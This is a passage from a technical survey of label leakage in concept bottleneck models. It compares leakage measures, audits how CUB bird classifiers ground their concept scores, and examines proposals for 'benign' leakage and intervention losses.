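The problem is less severe with more species, because a class-level label such as "curved beak" no longer identifies a single species. A continuous score can then reveal more than its concept label, and these measures can detect the extra information. But if the model produces the score by recognising the species and looking up its class-level label for "curved beak", the score adds nothing to that label, and the measures would find no leakage. Low leakage on CUB is therefore weak evidence that the concept scores are grounded.

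### The LEAK score and labels from foundation models

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, designed a measure that looks for label information where there should be little. Their LEAK score starts by ranking the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, from weakest to strongest. For each number ℓ from 1 to k, the total number of concepts, they train two linear classifiers on the first ℓ concepts. One uses the true values and the other uses the model's scores. The gap between their F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) shows how much more the model's scores reveal about the label. Then

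LEAK = (1 / kZ) Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0),

where Z is 1 minus the average F1 of the true concepts. LEAK is thus the share of the possible improvement over the true concepts that the model's scores achieve. If the true concepts average 0.9, for instance, a gap of only 0.05 at every step gives a LEAK of 0.5.

Because the classifiers are linear, LEAK can miss information that only a non-linear function could extract. But many concept bottleneck models have linear heads, which couldn't use that information directly either.

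Debole and colleagues used LEAK to test whether foundation models can replace human annotators. They compared an ordinary concept bottleneck model with four trained on machine-generated concept labels. For each dataset, all five models used the same list of concepts. The tasks were to find a red pill in a rendered 3D scene, predict a celebrity's recorded gender from a photograph, and identify birds in CUB. The table gives the LEAK scores.

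| Model and source of concept labels | 3D shapes | Celebrity faces | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, human labels | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Naïve, yes/no answers from LLaVA | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| LaBo, CLIP similarity | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Label-free, CLIP similarity | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO detections | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Machine-made labels had no consistent effect: with them, leakage was much higher in some models and lower in others. Human labels did not prevent leakage on any dataset. The LEAK of 0.99 on celebrity faces looks doubtful, because it implies an average F1 of at least 0.99 for the linear classifiers, but the model's own final layer reached only 0.95 with all the scores. Leakage there was probably high, but below 0.99.

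Low values also need careful interpretation. VLG-CBM scored 0.06 on the 3D shapes, but its label predictions were close to random, so there was little label information to find. On CUB, the label-free model's LEAK was only 0.01, even though its scores matched the human concept labels poorly and it identified species about as well as the ordinary model (F1 of 0.68 against 0.69). This isn't surprising if the 112 human labels were the usual class-level ones, because together those almost identify the species, so the model's scores could add little information about it.

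### Shuffling the concept labels

The shuffled-label test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced above, counts any accuracy above chance as leakage, without comparing scores with true concepts. It moves each image's concept labels as a set, which preserves how often each concept occurs and which concepts occur together.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, chance is 1%. The results with shuffled labels were:

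- 1.0% for the new latent-class model and for an ordinary model with binary concepts
- 5.0% for a stochastic concept bottleneck model, which represents the correlations between concepts
- 65.3% for the label-free model

The label-free model scored 64.8% with its real concept labels, so shuffling them did not lower its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, too, it remained almost as accurate as before, while the latent-class and binary models stayed at or near chance. However, the label-free method normally discards concepts that it can't predict well. It would have discarded all the shuffled ones, so this filter was turned off for the test. The result therefore shows only what the concept layer can pass on without the filter.

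The shuffled-label test shows whether a design lets label information reach the output when the concepts are useless. It is less informative about a particular trained model, because it requires training a new one. It also can't detect an output detector that depends on real labels. A model can learn to set "curved beak" by recognising a curlew only if that label goes with curlews in the training data, and shuffling removes that connection. A design could therefore score at chance in the test and still produce a model that ignores beaks when trained on the original labels.

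### A model that bypasses its concepts

These measures are hard to check on real datasets, because nobody knows exactly how the label depends on the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) presents a synthetic benchmark in which the rule linking concepts to labels is known. The task is to classify pictures of fictional robots as "Glorps" or "Drents" from body features such as head shape and foot shape. The researchers control the rule, the pictures and the list of concepts, so they can remove a relevant concept and see how this affects different models.

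In one version, the concept list covers only the six types of foot that appear in the training pictures, but 40% of the test robots have one of four other types. The researchers trained four kinds of model on this incomplete list and measured their leakage. The four were an ordinary concept bottleneck model, a concept embedding model, a probabilistic model (ProbCBM) that represents concepts as random variables, and an energy-based model (ECBM).

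They also ran a simple test that replaced each concept score with the model's own yes-or-no answer. If a model gives "pointy feet" a score of 0.8, the test sets the concept to "present". No concept's yes-or-no value changes, so a drop in accuracy means that the prediction relied on something other than those values.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy with its own answers (percentage points) |
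|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 |
| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 |

The leakage scores come from a single training run, and the accuracy changes cover only the robots the researchers' procedure selected for correction. Even so, ECBM reveals a clear blind spot in the leakage scores. It has almost no leakage by either measure, but only because it initially predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. It switches to the concepts once someone corrects one, which is why its own answers change its accuracy. With three sets of automatically generated concepts, accuracy dropped by 40 to 45 points. A person who saw only the leakage scores would choose ECBM as the cleanest of the four.

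The opposite error is also possible, because CTL measures whether a score contains label information, not whether the model uses it. The ordinary model's CTL is above zero, but replacing its scores with yes-or-no values did not affect its accuracy. Its label predictor learned from true binary concepts and apparently did not use the extra information.

The concept embedding model's embeddings also contained information that its label predictor made little use of. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet was 99% accurate at telling from the embeddings whether the feet were pointy. A probe trained on familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The label predictor was also trained only on familiar feet.

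### Which failure each measure detects

The table matches the measures to the four failures described at the start: a score that tracks the label itself, a concept score with extra label information, a side channel, and a linear concept layer that the head makes redundant.

| Measure | Score tracks the label | Extra label information | Side channel | Redundant linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
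| CTL | If it reveals more about the label than the true concept does | Yes, one score at a time | No | No |
| ICL | Only if several scores do so | Only what scores share | No | No |
| Conditional estimate | Yes, unless the concept labels already contain the same information | Yes, across all scores | Only if the tester includes the channel's values | No |
| LEAK | If it beats the true concepts in a linear classifier | If a linear classifier can read it | No | No |
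| Shuffled labels | No | If the design lets it through | Yes | Yes, if there are enough concepts |
| Model's own answers | No, if the score is already close to 0 or 1 | If the model uses it | Only if correcting a concept alters the channel or shuts it off | Not reliably |

Output detectors are the hardest to identify with these measures, because none of them estimates I(S; C | O), the information the score gives about the concept once the model's output is known. A more direct check is to compute the concept's AUROC only among inputs that received the same answer. In the invented example, among the photographs that the model classifies as "curlew", the score that repeats the answer has an AUROC of 0.5 and the genuine beak detector has an AUROC of 1. This check needs no entropy estimates or extra classifiers, but it needs labels for individual photographs.

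## Where does a bird classifier's accuracy come from if not from its concepts?

Concept models often name the right species in more than 70% of CUB photographs and get about 95% of the concepts right. In their audit of the benchmark, Saralajew and colleagues investigated where this accuracy comes from. They considered two ways it could mislead. The species prediction may depend on information that bypasses the concept scores, or the scores may depend on signs of the species rather than on the parts they are named after.

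### One list of concepts per species

CUB's photographs are usually split into 5,994 for training and 5,794 for testing. For each photograph, a single worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, recorded which of 312 attributes the bird had. The worker rated the certainty of each answer from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definite). The dataset also marks the positions of 15 body parts, such as the beak, tail and left wing.

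Few concept models use these per-image labels unchanged. Koh and colleagues gave each species the majority label for each attribute, then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had, because rare attributes provide too few positive examples to learn from. This left the 112 concepts that most later work uses. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) confirms that this majority voting improves overall performance but can harm fairness.

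The vote also allows what Saralajew and colleagues call the lookup solution, in which an encoder identifies the species and outputs that species' list of 112 concept values. If the species is right, every concept is right. If the species is wrong, the only wrong concepts are those on which the two species differ. For a model that does nothing but look up the list,

concept error = species error × average share of concepts on which the true and predicted species differ.

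Koh and colleagues' independent models got 24% of species and 3.4% of concepts wrong. A model that only identified the species and looked up its concepts would have the same error rates if the species it confused differed on 14% of the concepts, or about 16 of the 112, which seems plausible for birds that look alike. Koh and colleagues took the low concept error as a sign that the scores matched the true concepts, although they noted that spurious correlations could also produce high concept accuracy. On CUB, we can't tell from this figure which explanation is right. Their knee x-rays don't have this problem because each x-ray has its own concept labels.

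Most birds lack most of CUB's 112 concepts, so a model can also get high concept accuracy by answering "absent" nearly every time. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) evaluated one model that almost never reported the attribute being tested. It still scored 79% on CUB's concepts, presumably in this way.

Machine-made labels can create an even simpler lookup. VLG-CBM, one of the models in the LEAK comparison above, normally labels a concept as present only in images of particular classes. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced its concepts for CUB with random words. The model still came close to an ordinary classifier's accuracy while using only one or two concepts per prediction. This is because learning a concept that is positive for a single class is almost the same as learning the class. When the researchers instead checked each concept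 against every image, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts.

### What the labels for individual photographs show

Saralajew and colleagues found that the class-level labels agree with the original per-image labels on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the answers that workers marked as definite raises this to 84% but discards almost half the pairs. In roughly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the class-level labels mark as absent. This can happen when males and females have different plumage and the majority vote leaves out the less common one. In the other third, the class-level labels include a concept that the worker did not see, often because the bird's pose hid it.

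The researchers conclude that a model which followed the evidence in each photograph would score about 82% against the class-level labels, so a score near 95% must depend on cues to the species. This is probably right, but the true ceiling for such a model may be somewhat above 82%, because workers' mistakes can also lower their agreement with the class-level labels. If every crow visibly had black wings and one worker in ten marked them wrongly, workers would agree with the class-level label 90% of the time, while a perfect observer would always agree. Restricting the comparison to definite answers doesn't rule out this kind of error, since a worker can be certain and wrong.

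The per-image labels also give a rough idea of how well concepts alone can identify a species. Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on the human labels, without the photographs. The best, a small neural network, identified the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The researchers could not run the same test on the class-level labels, because each species has a unique list that a classifier could memorise.

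This 37.5% is a reference point rather than an upper limit, because worker errors lower it and yes-or-no answers leave out detail that an image model could legitimately use, such as how curved a beak is. But published models are about twice as accurate, so the difference needs an explanation.

### Swapping one attribute

A more direct test for lookup is to show a model a familiar species with one attribute changed. Bader and colleagues used an image generator to make 38,400 such pictures, covering 33 CUB species and 768 combinations, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Prompts alone often produced an ordinary blue jay, so they generated two pictures together, one of the target species and one of a bird that naturally has the new attribute. The two pictures shared most of their early generation steps and then gradually separated. Software and human reviewers removed pictures in which the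 change had failed.

People identified the new attribute 94% of the time. An independently trained concept bottleneck model detected it 41% of the time, even though it got 96.7% of CUB's concepts right. A jointly trained model detected it 34% of the time. These models also reported the attribute the researchers had removed in almost half the pictures. One model gave the blue jay with the yellow crown exactly the list of concepts for an ordinary blue jay.

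Bader and colleagues describe the detection rates as worse than chance, but their 50% baseline is harsh for models that mark most concepts as absent. The pictures are also synthetic, which may make the concepts harder to detect. But this difficulty can't easily explain why the models so often reported an attribute that was no longer there, whereas the species list can.

Training on per-image labels did not solve the problem. It cut false reports of the removed attribute to 26% for the independent model and 33% for the joint model, but it also lowered detection of the new attribute to 33% and 27%, respectively. Species and attributes are still correlated in the per-image training data, and a model can exploit that correlation.

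### Information outside the visible scores

Saralajew and colleagues audited two models, an ordinary joint concept bottleneck model and a concept embedding model. For each concept i, the second computes a score p_i and two vectors from the photograph, one for "present" and one for "absent", and passes their mixture to the label predictor:

v_i = p_i v_i⁺ + (1 − p_i) v_i⁻.

In the audited version, each vector has 16 entries, so the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers, while a person sees 112 scores. Two birds can both have a "curved beak" score of 1 and still have different vectors, because the model computes v_i⁺ separately for each photograph.

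To test how well the visible scores predict the species, the researchers trained linear probes on them. They repeated this with the scores rounded to 0 or 1, and with the concept embedding model's vectors. The table shows species accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and concept labels | Model's own answer | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
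| Concept embedding, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Ordinary, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| Concept embedding, per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Ordinary, per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |

The bypass gap is the model's own accuracy minus the accuracy of a probe on its scores. A positive gap suggests that the model's answer uses information that the scores don't show. The concept embedding model's gap is 7.2 percentage points with class-level labels and 15.3 with per-image labels. The ordinary model also has gaps, of 3.6 and 1.0 points, but its design provides no path around the scores. Its gaps more likely arise because the label predictor was trained together with the encoder and the probe was fitted afterwards, a mismatch the audit acknowledges. The same mismatch might account for up to half of the concept embedding model's gap with class-level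 labels, but it doesn't easily explain the much larger gap with per-image labels.

The information missing from the scores is in the vectors. A probe on the vectors is more accurate than a probe on the scores, and this difference, the embedding gap, is 5.3 points with class-level labels and 16.3 points with per-image labels. The vector probe nearly matches or slightly exceeds the model's own accuracy, which is also evidence that linear probes are strong enough for this comparison.

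The encoding gap is how much accuracy the score probe loses when the scores are rounded. With per-image labels, it is 13.5 points for the concept embedding model and 5.1 for the ordinary one, so some information about the species is in the exact values of the scores. With class-level labels, the gap is below one point for both models. This doesn't rule out leakage, because the rounded scores already nearly match a species' list of concepts. The concept embedding model's 112 rounded answers differed from the nearest species' list on an average of only 3.9 concepts, while the human labels for a photograph differ from its own species' list on about 20. Choosing the species with the nearest list gave the right one 70.5% of the time.

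With per-image labels, the ordinary model's rounded answers still identified the species 52% of the time, well above the 37.5% possible from the human labels. They also matched the class-level labels, which the model had not trained on, more often than they matched its training labels (84% against 80%). The model may have relied on cues to the species, or training may have averaged out the workers' random errors, making its answers more accurate than theirs. The probes can't distinguish between these explanations.

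### Shrinking the visible patch

To see how information about the species enters the scores, Saralajew and colleagues built a simplified model and changed one part at a time. At each position (u, v) in the image, it computes a separate vector z_i for each concept and compares it with a learned concept vector p_i. The score is the best match anywhere in the image:

s_i(x) = max over (u, v) of cos(z_i(u, v), p_i).

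A linear probe then predicts the species from the 112 scores alone, so no information can bypass them.

The most important change was to the receptive field, the area of the image that can affect each vector. In ResNet50, a standard image network, the receptive field covers most or all of the picture. The researchers replaced ResNet50 with BagNet, a network in which each vector depends only on a small square, 33 pixels wide. Their images were cropped around the bird and were 224 pixels wide, so each square covers about 2% of the image. All the models in the table learned from class-level labels.

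| Visible patch | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts and species jointly | 70.6% | 55.0% |

The researchers conclude that most of the species information in the whole-image scores comes from beyond a local patch. But some of the accuracy lost by using smaller patches may have been legitimate. A small patch may not show the shape of a wing or a pattern across the breast, so shrinking the patch removes evidence for the concepts as well as evidence of the species. Replacing one network with another may also change more than the patch size, and the audit did not cover every combination of settings. The audit is therefore better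 evidence of how species information gets into the scores than of exactly how the 72% should be divided.

Joint training with the same small patches raised species accuracy from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%, which is lower than a model could get by almost always answering "absent". Concept AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, also fell, from 0.83 to 0.72, so a badly placed cut-off can't fully explain the drop in concept accuracy. This drop is expected when errors in predicting the species can change the concept encoder, and the results show that small patches alone don't prevent it.

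The audit also tested models that use one shared vector for all concepts at each position. With 33-pixel patches, this lowered concept accuracy to 77% and species accuracy to 21%. A vector can't point in the same direction as several very different concept vectors, so one shared vector can't closely match all the concepts visible in a patch, such as a wing's colour and its pattern. Separate vectors seem to be necessary for this kind of scoring to work, and the result provides little evidence about leakage.

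A fourth possible source is the length of the feature vector. Ordinary concept scores are dot products, so a longer vector can raise many scores at once without matching any one concept better. In a separate experiment on a standard model, fixing the lengths of both the feature and concept vectors cut species accuracy from 40% to 3%, while concept accuracy stayed near 82%. Saralajew and colleagues infer that length carries information about the species. But this model used the same feature vector for every concept, so competition between concepts could also explain the drop.

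With 33-pixel patches and no joint training, the scores predict species with 43% accuracy, close to the 37.5% from human labels. But their concept accuracy against class-level labels is still 90%, well above the 82% that the workers' answers reach, so even a small patch must often reveal the species. The similar species accuracy therefore does not show that the scores now measure the concepts.

### The head as evidence for other parts

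The small-patch model lets us trace a score to the exact square that produced it. Saralajew and colleagues counted a square as correct if its centre was within about 34 pixels of the marked position of the right body part. They included only concepts that the worker marked as present with reasonable certainty, that the model also predicted, and whose body part was visible. The table gives the share of correct locations.

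| Body part | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, where every bird of a species has the same concept labels, the model mostly uses the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. Training encourages this because the patch that best identifies the species is then the best evidence for all its concepts, and for birds that patch is often on the head. Each concept's score uses only the best match in the image, so the wing need not contribute to a "wing colour" score at all.

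Per-image labels make the locations more balanced but not accurate. A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a yellow wing and a yellow belly, and measured how often the chosen patch was closer to the right part. The rate was 57% with per-image labels and 52% with class-level labels, where chance is 50%. Tails and legs are small and at the edge of the bird, which may explain part of their poor results.

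Earlier work found similar problems in models that use the whole image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* showed saliency maps for individual examples, and *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a benchmark. The benchmark draws a box around the point that seemed to influence each concept score most, and checks whether the box contains the right body part. Standard concept bottleneck models scored between 12 and 26 out of 100 across eight image networks.

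Their own model compares parts of the image with learned examples and scored between 42 and 71, with no loss of species accuracy. That seems to conflict with the audit, where relying on local evidence greatly reduced accuracy. The results probably differ because their method encourages scores to peak in the right place but doesn't limit what each position can depend on. In a deep network, the features at the position of the wing can also contain information about the head. Still, removing the relevant part lowered concept accuracy much more in their model than in a version without the extra training, so the improvement in grounding appears real.

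### Hiding the relevant part

Any model can be tested by hiding the body part and checking whether the score drops. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part belonging to each concept and compared this with blurring a random area or an unrelated part. In the small-patch model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the right part lowered the score by 0.437 on average, which was 0.355 more than blurring a random area. Most of the drop came from the head. Blurring the head lowered the score for head concepts by 0.755, but blurring other parts lowered the score for their own concepts by only 0.135.

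In the concept embedding model, hiding the body part a concept describes lowered that concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. That drop was 0.017 larger than for hiding a random area and 0.003 larger than for hiding an unrelated part. Yet hiding the described part changed the model's species prediction in 19.4% of cases. A person watching the "curved beak" score would usually see almost no change when the beak was hidden, even if the predicted species changed.

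This change may have come through the model's vectors. But the average drop of 0.034 covers only the score named after the hidden part, so other scores may also have contributed. The numbers would even fit a score that only looks up the species. Such a score falls from 1 to 0 only if the new species lacks the concept. If that happened in about one in six of the changed predictions, the average drop would be close to 0.034.

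Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues got almost the same result with black masks in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024). On CUB, masking the relevant part changed the concept embedding model's scores by 0.035, and masking an irrelevant part changed them by 0.034. For an ordinary bottleneck model, the changes were 0.113 and 0.107. The researchers also tested the models on pictures of simple shapes whose positions and types were independent, so that one shape gave no clue to another. On these pictures, the ordinary model's scores changed by 0.50 for relevant masks and 0.05 for irrelevant ones, which suggests that the bird data cause much of its problem. The concept embedding model's scores still changed by similar amounts, 0.38 and 0.36, so its insensitivity to location can't come only from correlations between concepts.

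Models that learn without human concept labels are not much better at basing their concept scores on the right part of the bird. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) blacked out the relevant part in CUB photographs, and two such models kept 87% and 90% of their original concept scores. The researchers' own model, designed to use the right regions, still kept 79%.

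Masks and blurs make pictures look unnatural, which could change scores for reasons unrelated to the concept. The comparison with irrelevant masks helps control for this, and three groups that hid parts in different ways found weak effects on CUB. The audit's comparison between its own two models is less reliable, because they differ in image network, cropping and score scale.

Saralajew and colleagues did not test what happens when a person corrects a score. Koh and colleagues had found that such corrections considerably improve species accuracy on CUB, but they took the corrected values from the class-level labels, so each correction gave the label predictor another entry from the true species' list. They replaced a concept only if the part was visible, and still described the results as optimistic because birds of one species do not always share the same attributes. A person reporting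 what is in the photograph would sometimes enter a different value, especially for a bird with unusual plumage, so the improvement could be smaller.

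## Is label information in a concept layer always harmful?

Most of the research described so far treats label information in concept scores as a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga disputed this in July 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML. He sorts the usual objections into three claims: that leakage makes models respond badly to human corrections, makes them less interpretable, and makes them less safe. He contests the first two. He accepts that leakage can do harm, but argues that useful models often need some of it and that suitable training can make it "benign".

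### Why a model without leakage loses accuracy

Espinosa Zarlenga's argument starts from the premise that concept sets are usually incomplete. Labelling many concepts for every image is expensive, and it is hard to know in advance which ones a task will need. Generating concept lists automatically doesn't solve the problem, since label-free models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary classifiers in their developers' own tests. A label predictor can't recover label information that the true concepts lack, so a more accurate model must get it from somewhere else. Espinosa Zarlenga counts all such information as leakage, even when it comes through a side channel. He also assumes, citing user studies, that users won't give up much accuracy for interpretability.

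A test on a language model supports the same conclusion. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the model's internal state is the sum of known concept features, unknown ones, and a residual that holds whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Removing the residual guarantees that the whole state comes from concept features, but it lowered the model's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday inference, from about 0.36 to 0.31. Guessing gives 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance, and the developers kept the residual.

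### The definition of benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga splits the representation of each concept i into two parts. The first, C̄_i, is the part that changes when someone corrects the concept. The second, R_i, is everything else. With R for all the second parts together, leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remaining parts keep all the label information that is in the input but missing from the true concepts.
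- Localisation: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i). Here Ĉ_−i stands for the representations of all the other concepts, and C_−i for their true values. The part that a correction changes adds as much label information to the rest of the representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

Suppose a concept list includes "curved beak" but omits leg colour. If leg colour helps to identify the species, sufficiency requires the rest of the layer to record it. Localisation fails if the rest of the layer also holds a second copy of the beak information, because the model could keep using that copy after a person corrects the beak score.

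The split is easiest to see in a hybrid concept bottleneck model, which passes both named scores and unnamed activations to the label predictor. C̄_i is the named score, and R consists of the unnamed activations. These activations are a side channel, like the unnamed third score that Mahinpei and colleagues added to their small example.

The two conditions describe what information the label predictor has, not how the predictor uses it. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that a hybrid model could meet both and still ignore the named scores. He therefore presents benign leakage as necessary but not sufficient for a model that is both accurate and responsive to corrections.

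### The intervention loss

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual training objective:

L_int = E[L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)].

This is the label loss after someone sets every named concept to its true value c and leaves the unnamed part as the encoder computed it. The extra term requires only one more pass through the label predictor.

The link to sufficiency follows from a short derivation. After the corrections, the label predictor receives C and R. If it makes the best possible use of them, its average cross-entropy is

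H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so the encoder can reduce the loss only by increasing I(Y; R | C), which is at most I(Y; X | C). The derivation assumes that corrections leave R intact, but in an ordinary bottleneck with one number per concept, they change it. Overwriting all the scores erases any leaked information, and the new term then has the same effect as independent training, which trains the label predictor on true concepts.

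The case for localisation is weaker. It relies on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural network training to find simple solutions before complicated ones. Training repeatedly puts the true value of "curved beak" in the same position, so the simplest label predictor reads it there, and the encoder has to supply only what is missing. Storing a second copy of the beak information elsewhere would make the solution more complicated. This is plausible, but Espinosa Zarlenga offers it as a hypothesis, and no term in the loss directly penalises a second copy.

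Concept embedding models already train in a similar way. Their standard procedure replaces each concept with its true value 25% of the time, which may explain why they respond well to corrections despite their leakage.

### Results with 22 bird concepts

The main experiments used 22 of CUB's usual 112 concepts, from seven randomly chosen concept groups. The hybrid model had 500 unnamed activations in addition to its 22 named scores. Espinosa Zarlenga compared it with an independently trained model that had no side channel.

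An intervention curve shows how label accuracy changes as true values replace more of the concept scores. Without the new loss, the curves of the large hybrid and several other leaky models did not rise. Adding the loss made the hybrid highly responsive to corrections, and after several of them it was more accurate than the non-leaky model with every concept corrected.

Before any corrections, the hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds and the non-leaky model 47.6%. Their average concept AUROC was almost the same (0.937 and 0.939). Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two linear heads. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, close to the 4.45 for two non-leaky models trained from different random starts. The overlap was 2.01 for a hybrid trained without the new loss.

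He found similar improvements in responsiveness on four other tasks, including one with only nine concepts for 50 kinds of animal. On that task, the method stopped working for joint models without a side channel, which began with higher accuracy than the independent model but lost accuracy as corrections overwrote the leaked information.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tested the intervention loss in a related design. With 20 unnamed variables, the model responded to corrections even without the loss. With 500, corrections left its accuracy almost unchanged unless training included the loss. A large set of unnamed variables can therefore make the named concepts nearly irrelevant, and training with the loss can prevent this.

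Their results also help explain the low accuracy of non-leaky models. The table gives label accuracy before corrections, except in the first row, which is for a linear classifier the researchers trained on the true concepts.

| Model | 22 bird concepts | 9 animal concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Non-leaky model with binary concepts | 47.9% | 68.2% |
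| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Marcou and colleagues' model | 68.2% | 91.8% |

The 22 true bird concepts are enough for 84.9% accuracy, so the missing concepts can't account for most of the non-leaky model's errors. The larger problem is that the model gets some of the 22 concepts wrong. Even if it got each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, all 22 would be right in only about a third of photographs. Much of the side channel's benefit on birds may therefore come from compensating for wrong concept scores, in which case the model can name the right species while showing a person the wrong concepts.

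The animal results better support Espinosa Zarlenga's argument. Both leaky models were about 16 points more accurate than a classifier given the true concepts, so they must have used information that the nine concepts lack.

### Responding to corrections is different from being grounded

A rising intervention curve shows that the label predictor uses the value a person enters, but not what determined the score before the person changed it.

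One of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments illustrates the difference. He trained an ordinary classifier with no concept loss, but assigned a concept to each of 22 neurons near its output. During training, the intervention loss replaced those neurons' values with the true concepts. The trained network responded to corrections, and the 22 neurons predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUROC of 0.808. He takes this as a sign that the intervention loss encourages localisation.

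There is another explanation for that figure. The intervention loss trains the head to treat a high "curved beak" value as evidence for species with curved beaks. The label loss then raises the neuron's value whenever the photograph shows one of those species, through the same gradient that acts on scores in joint training. Because the concept labels are assigned by class, a neuron that responds to those species will match the labels fairly well, even in photographs where the beak is hidden. Nothing in the training specifically rewards the neuron for detecting a beak. The network could therefore respond well to corrections even though its named neurons are output detectors.

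The definition of benign leakage also allows a score that ignores its own concept, because its conditions compare only amounts of label information. In an invented example, a label has two equally common values, and the true "curved beak" concept agrees with it in 95% of photographs of each class. The score is a copy of the label with a random 5% of its values flipped, so it carries as much label information as the true concept, whatever the beak looks like. One unnamed activation marks the photographs in which the true concept and the label disagree.

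Both conditions hold exactly. The true concept and the mark together determine the label, so no label information is missing. Given the mark, the score and the true concept each carry 0.71 bits of information about the label. A label predictor that reverses the concept value in marked photographs is right 90.5% of the time before corrections and 100% of the time afterwards. The score matches the concept in 90.5% of photographs, but it is still an output detector by the working definition, because it carries no information about the beak among photographs that receive the same answer.

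In a similar response to Espinosa Zarlenga, Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage is benign, but argue that recognising it requires knowing where the extra information comes from and whether the scores are still grounded. Their audit of CUB, described above, found weak grounding in a concept embedding model, one of the leaky designs that respond well to corrections.

### When a correct value makes the answer worse

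The two conditions are incomplete even as an account of corrections. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that correcting a concept can increase the label error when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost holds.

Their example has a named concept C and a missing factor U, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a numerical label Y = C + bU. The concept score is wrong with probability p. The unnamed activation records whether the score and U differ, so the label predictor has to compare it with the score to recover U. When a person corrects a wrong score, the unnamed activation stays the same, and the comparison now gives the wrong value of U. The correction removes an error of 1 from the predicted label and introduces an error of b.

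With p = 0.01 and b = 10, correcting the concept raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1, although the unnamed activation lacks only 0.08 of the 1 bit that sufficiency requires. Verghese and colleagues say the harm can be arbitrarily large, but this is partly because b has no upper limit. If sufficiency held exactly in this example, the score would never be wrong and there would be nothing to correct. The proof therefore shows that nearly meeting the conditions is not enough to prevent harm.

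The intervention loss covers only the case in which people correct every concept, but in practice they will usually check only a few. To examine this problem, Verghese and colleagues chose 80 sets of 50 CUB concepts, trained hybrid models on each, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average label loss by 0.0198. With it, the same corrections lowered the loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the label loss still rose above its starting value at some point.

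To reduce this, they added a second term, the monotonic intervention loss:

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S)],

where ℓ_S is the label loss after someone has corrected the concepts in set S. The term penalises any increase in the label loss when one more concept is corrected. It reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4%, with almost no change in label accuracy.

The 91.2% sounds worse than it is, because one small increase anywhere in a sequence of 50 corrections is enough to count. With the intervention loss alone, the largest increase averaged only 0.0054. But these figures are averages over many photographs, so corrections may do more damage in individual cases. The intervention loss also raised the mean squared error of the concept scores from 0.141 to 0.156. With both terms, the error was 0.146. In this test, making the model more responsive to corrections made the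 scores that people would read somewhat less accurate.

Verghese and colleagues suggest that the label predictor learns to rely on particular combinations of concept scores and unnamed activations, including the model's usual mistakes. Correcting a concept can then produce a combination that did not occur in training. Marcou and colleagues model the concepts and unnamed variables as a joint Gaussian distribution, so correcting one concept also updates everything correlated with it. This might solve the problem, but they did not test whether it prevents harmful partial corrections.

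### How much the answer depends on the side channel

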